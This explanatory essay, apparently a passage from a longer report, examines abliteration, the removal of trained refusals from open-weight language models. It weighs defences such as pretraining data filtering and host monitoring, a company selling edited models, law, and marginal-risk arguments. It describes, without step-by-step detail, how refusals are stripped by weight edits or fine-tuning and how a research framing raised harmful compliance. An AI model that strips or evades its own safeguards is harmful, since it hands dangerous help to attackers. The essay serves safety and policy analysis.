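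Nobody can recall a released model. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it and passing it on. A company can, however, withdraw access to a hosted model, and Hadley gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example.

Whether a particular release is dangerous depends on what the model can do, so this evidence alone does not show that one is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence commissioned by the British government, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the most capable closed ones, according to the NPR story carried by WXXI News. If so, abilities that worry the developers of closed models today could be available without safeguards within a year.

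British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, as Hadley reports. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. For requests like these, r was already low, so abliteration would have had little left to remove.

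### What survives a download

Developers have other safeguards besides trained refusal, and they differ in what happens to them when the weights become public.

| Safeguard | Does it come with the downloaded model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | A weight edit or a short fine-tune can remove most of it |
| Training that protects refusal | Yes | It resists some edits but does little against harmful fine-tuning |
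| Filtering the pretraining data | Yes, as missing knowledge | Users can supply the knowledge in the prompt or through further training |
| Filters and monitoring by a host | No | They protect only the copies that the host runs |
| Staged or withheld release | Not applicable | It gives no further control once the weights are public |

Only filtering the training data changes what information a user can get from an abliterated model. Filtering lowers the formula's k for the chosen subject, and removing a refusal direction can't add facts the model never learned.

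### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of this idea on language models. The researchers wanted models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, they measured related but harmless knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark written by experts.

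They first searched every training document for terms from a list. Over 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to need further review. The rest were flagged, and a small text classifier could then check them to keep ordinary biology in the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining set. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

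They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the target biology but performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. In earlier research, attackers had consistently undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps or fewer.

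This is far more resistance than trained refusal offers, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data. A well-funded attacker could train on more text than the researchers did, though they would have to find suitable text, which abliteration doesn't require.

The unfiltered models also had fairly little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, and left out the usual instruction training. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model. It's weaker evidence that filtering would work on a model that could infer the missing facts from general science.

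The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking, listed earlier as representation rerouting, helped against this. But none of the safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

More recent work tries to make the knowledge harder to put back. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They tested this with medicine as the unwanted subject, fine-tuning the resulting models on biomedical text. At one billion parameters, these models needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as models trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text.

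Nobody knows whether these gains hold for the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. That trend is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 1,500 times as many. The paper also mentions a less encouraging result for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers left certain viral genomes out of the training data, but other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

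Filtering out whole documents can also remove useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. Filtering individual tokens is one possible remedy.

Another approach, used in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is to confine the unwanted knowledge to a separable part of the network. A single training run then produces two versions of the model. A developer could host the complete version for trusted users and release the weights of the version without that knowledge. So far this is a proof of concept, since the experiments removed knowledge of Spanish, or of biology learned from Wikipedia, and the models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities.

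Filtering probably suits specialized facts that few legitimate users need. It is less promising for malware, because a model that can't reason about vulnerable code is also less useful for repairing it. It would hardly help against scams or harassment, which need little more than ordinary writing skill. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, raises the political objection that the same techniques can remove historical events or viewpoints from what a model knows.

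### Controls that depend on a host

Besides screening text and closing accounts, a company that hosts a model can limit the number of requests and monitor use, as Brugere and colleagues note. It can also change these controls when it discovers a new kind of misuse. The law firm Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* warns that companies using hosted models may still be exposed to abliteration if their suppliers rely on open-weight models or their employees run such models privately.

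Hosted models also answer some harmful requests. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark of 27 models, four of them closed. Hadley reports that models fully refused 57% of nearly 2,500 harmful prompts and, for another 15%, warned about the danger but still supplied the content. Changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, so safety in the pilot didn't depend mainly on whether a model was open or closed. That difference matters more after a failure, because only a host can correct every copy in use.

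A developer can delay losing control of a model by hosting it before releasing its weights. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American assessment appeared on 23 July, while Moonshot still controlled access. But the institutes tested the hosted model with its safety training intact, so the results couldn't show how it would behave after someone edited its weights.

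Hadley therefore proposes that developers try to remove their own model's refusals before release and publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be proportionate. He estimates that a competent team could run the test in a few weeks, and he knows of no developer that has published the results of one for a major open-weight release.

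Such a test would be most useful if it measured capability as well as refusal. A failed attempt to remove refusals doesn't prove that they are secure, because the testers may have used the wrong edit. It is safer to assume that someone will eventually find an edit that works, so the unrestricted model's capability is the more important result.

### Selling access to edited models

Few individuals own the hardware needed to run large models, so abliterating one doesn't by itself make it usable by everyone. Hosting services remove that barrier by running the models for their customers. For example, the company Abliteration, founded in 2025 and based in Palo Alto, California, sells access to edited open-weight models through a website and an API.

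In August 2026, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's claim that the edit changes nothing else, so reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". That is plausible for many edits, but the exceptions described earlier are large enough that customers should want measurements of this model. In October, the company added a cheaper service based on a DeepSeek model.

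The company Abliteration says its products are for offensive security work, simulated attacks and tests of AI agents. SC Media, summarizing a TechCrunch report from September 2026, quotes a co-founder, identified as Devon, who wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. The company advertises a model that "doesn't say no", but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

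The company offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own restrictions. It was also working on preventing violent uses, but SC Media notes that it hadn't yet added robust identity verification. Without that, the company has little way to tell a security tester from a criminal posing as one.

The company also promises not to keep customers' inputs or outputs, according to its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*. This is useful to a security firm that handles a client's confidential code, but it also means the company would have no record to examine if someone later reported misuse. A company that hosts edited models could apply the same controls as any other host, so these gaps result from the company's choices rather than from abliteration itself.

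Wright recounts that TechCrunch's reporters found the service would write code for stealing passwords saved in a browser and would help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. That the service complied doesn't show that its answers would have worked, and the reporters might also have gotten them from an unedited model or a search engine.

Critics object to both the product and the lack of regulation. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm, SC Media reports. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Wright also objects to the timing, because the cheaper service appeared in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used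 by roughly seven in ten websites. Defenders were rushing to repair their sites, and attackers had an obvious use for a model that would help them exploit the flaws.

### Law and official guidance

Under US federal policy, pre-release testing is largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models and a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. According to Gizmodo, the resulting framework exempts all open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Testing before release matters most for open-source models, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

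In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to House lawmakers. Anyone can download thousands of these models from Hugging Face, but Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said after the demonstration that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market", in a video quoted by WXXI News. A crackdown on illicit sellers would miss most of the supply, while a rule aimed at public hosting sites would also affect researchers and hobbyists.

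The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties mainly on a model's provider. It exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them adversarially and reduce the risks, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 calls for them to make safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

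People who edit a model are less likely to have these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as its provider only if the change uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Abliteration requires no training, so it falls far below that threshold. In effect, European law makes the original developer responsible for anticipating the edit.

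The International AI Safety Report 2026, which is not legally binding, recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release and says that hosting platforms can restrict models specifically trained for harmful purposes, according to WXXI News. Many abliterated models might fall outside such a restriction, because their makers removed refusals in general rather than training the models for a particular harm. The report also acknowledges that the same features can serve medicine, research or misuse, and that legitimate use is difficult to distinguish from misuse once the weights are public.

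Hadley would extend duties to repositories and companies that run models for others. He thinks these companies are well placed to check customers who use edited models at scale. Such checks could work for services like Abliteration's, but not for someone who runs a model at home. Removing models from a popular site would make them harder to find but would not eliminate them. Weidmann told NPR that he was preparing to keep his abliteration tool available if platforms took down abliterated models.

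### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Two people can agree that a model's refusals are removable and still disagree about whether to release it, because they estimate its marginal risk differently.

Supporters of open weights point to benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. Researchers can examine the model itself, and a hospital or law firm can keep confidential data on its own machines. Smaller companies and countries can run capable systems without depending on a few large developers. Hadley accepts most of this and says explicitly that he is not arguing against publishing weights. O'Brien and colleagues also list transparency and wider access to power as advantages.

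If an unrestricted model adds little to what a search engine already provides, withholding it loses these benefits and prevents almost no harm. In that case, a developer could reasonably release the model knowing that people will abliterate it. But if the model would let many more people carry out serious attacks, it would be reckless to base the release decision on how it behaves with refusals intact rather than on what it can do without them.

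Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much the models added beyond a web search. For each prompt, its researchers ran equivalent searches automatically, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the model's response against it. Hadley reports that around a third of responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information.

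These findings are evidence that models do more than repeat what is online, but they come from an organization that campaigns for more testing and that built and graded the benchmark itself. A person who gets a better answer from a model than from a search would also still need materials, practical skill and the intention to use them to carry out a successful attack.

The results are less informative about abliteration itself, because only two of the 27 models had their safeguards deliberately removed. At least 13 of the 15 models that exceeded public information therefore did so with their original training. The risk that a model adds beyond web search is thus different from any further risk from removing its safeguards.

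The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of prompts, while average compliance with a research framing was 42%, including those two models. By this rough comparison, abliteration would have about doubled the chance of an answer on the first attempt for someone willing to lie about their purpose. The pilot allowed no follow-up questions or jailbreak prompts, so the difference could be smaller for a user who keeps rephrasing.

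Hadley cites an argument by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple and accessible tools. He agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an abliterated model on private hardware has those qualities and leaves no account or log with a provider.

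He also argues that looking for one decisive piece of information misses the effect of many small ones. Over a long conversation, a model might correct misunderstandings, ease a user's doubts and treat a violent plan as a serious project. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, has seen abliterated models cheerfully encourage violent ideas, and told NPR he worries about how this encouragement affects isolated people. A comparison with web search would miss this plausible harm, but a demonstration can't show how often it leads to violence.

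Actual cases don't settle the matter either. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. Hadley doesn't give a separate figure for edited models, and the count can't show which attacks would have failed without AI. A low number of confirmed cases would also be only weak evidence of low risk, because private use leaves no record with a developer.

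Whether a release's risk looks acceptable can depend on the baseline. A developer might compare a new model with existing open-weight models and find only a small increase in risk. The next developer could do the same, with the first model now part of the baseline. Each release might then look acceptable even if the total increase over several years were large. Comparing every release with web search alone would avoid this, but it would count abilities that earlier releases had already made permanently available as risk added by the new model.

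Marginal risk also depends on whether defenders act before attackers do. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and repair flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open-weight models. If so, delaying an open-weight release by a few months could prevent real harm in cybersecurity, where a repair can make an attack useless. A delay would help less with biological weapons, because protecting people takes longer than patching software.

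To isolate the effect of abliteration, researchers could randomly assign people to do the same harmless stand-in task with web search, an unedited model or its abliterated version. The results would show how much the unedited model helps beyond search and how much abliteration adds to that. Participants would need time to rephrase their requests, since one refusal is weak evidence of what a determined user can get.
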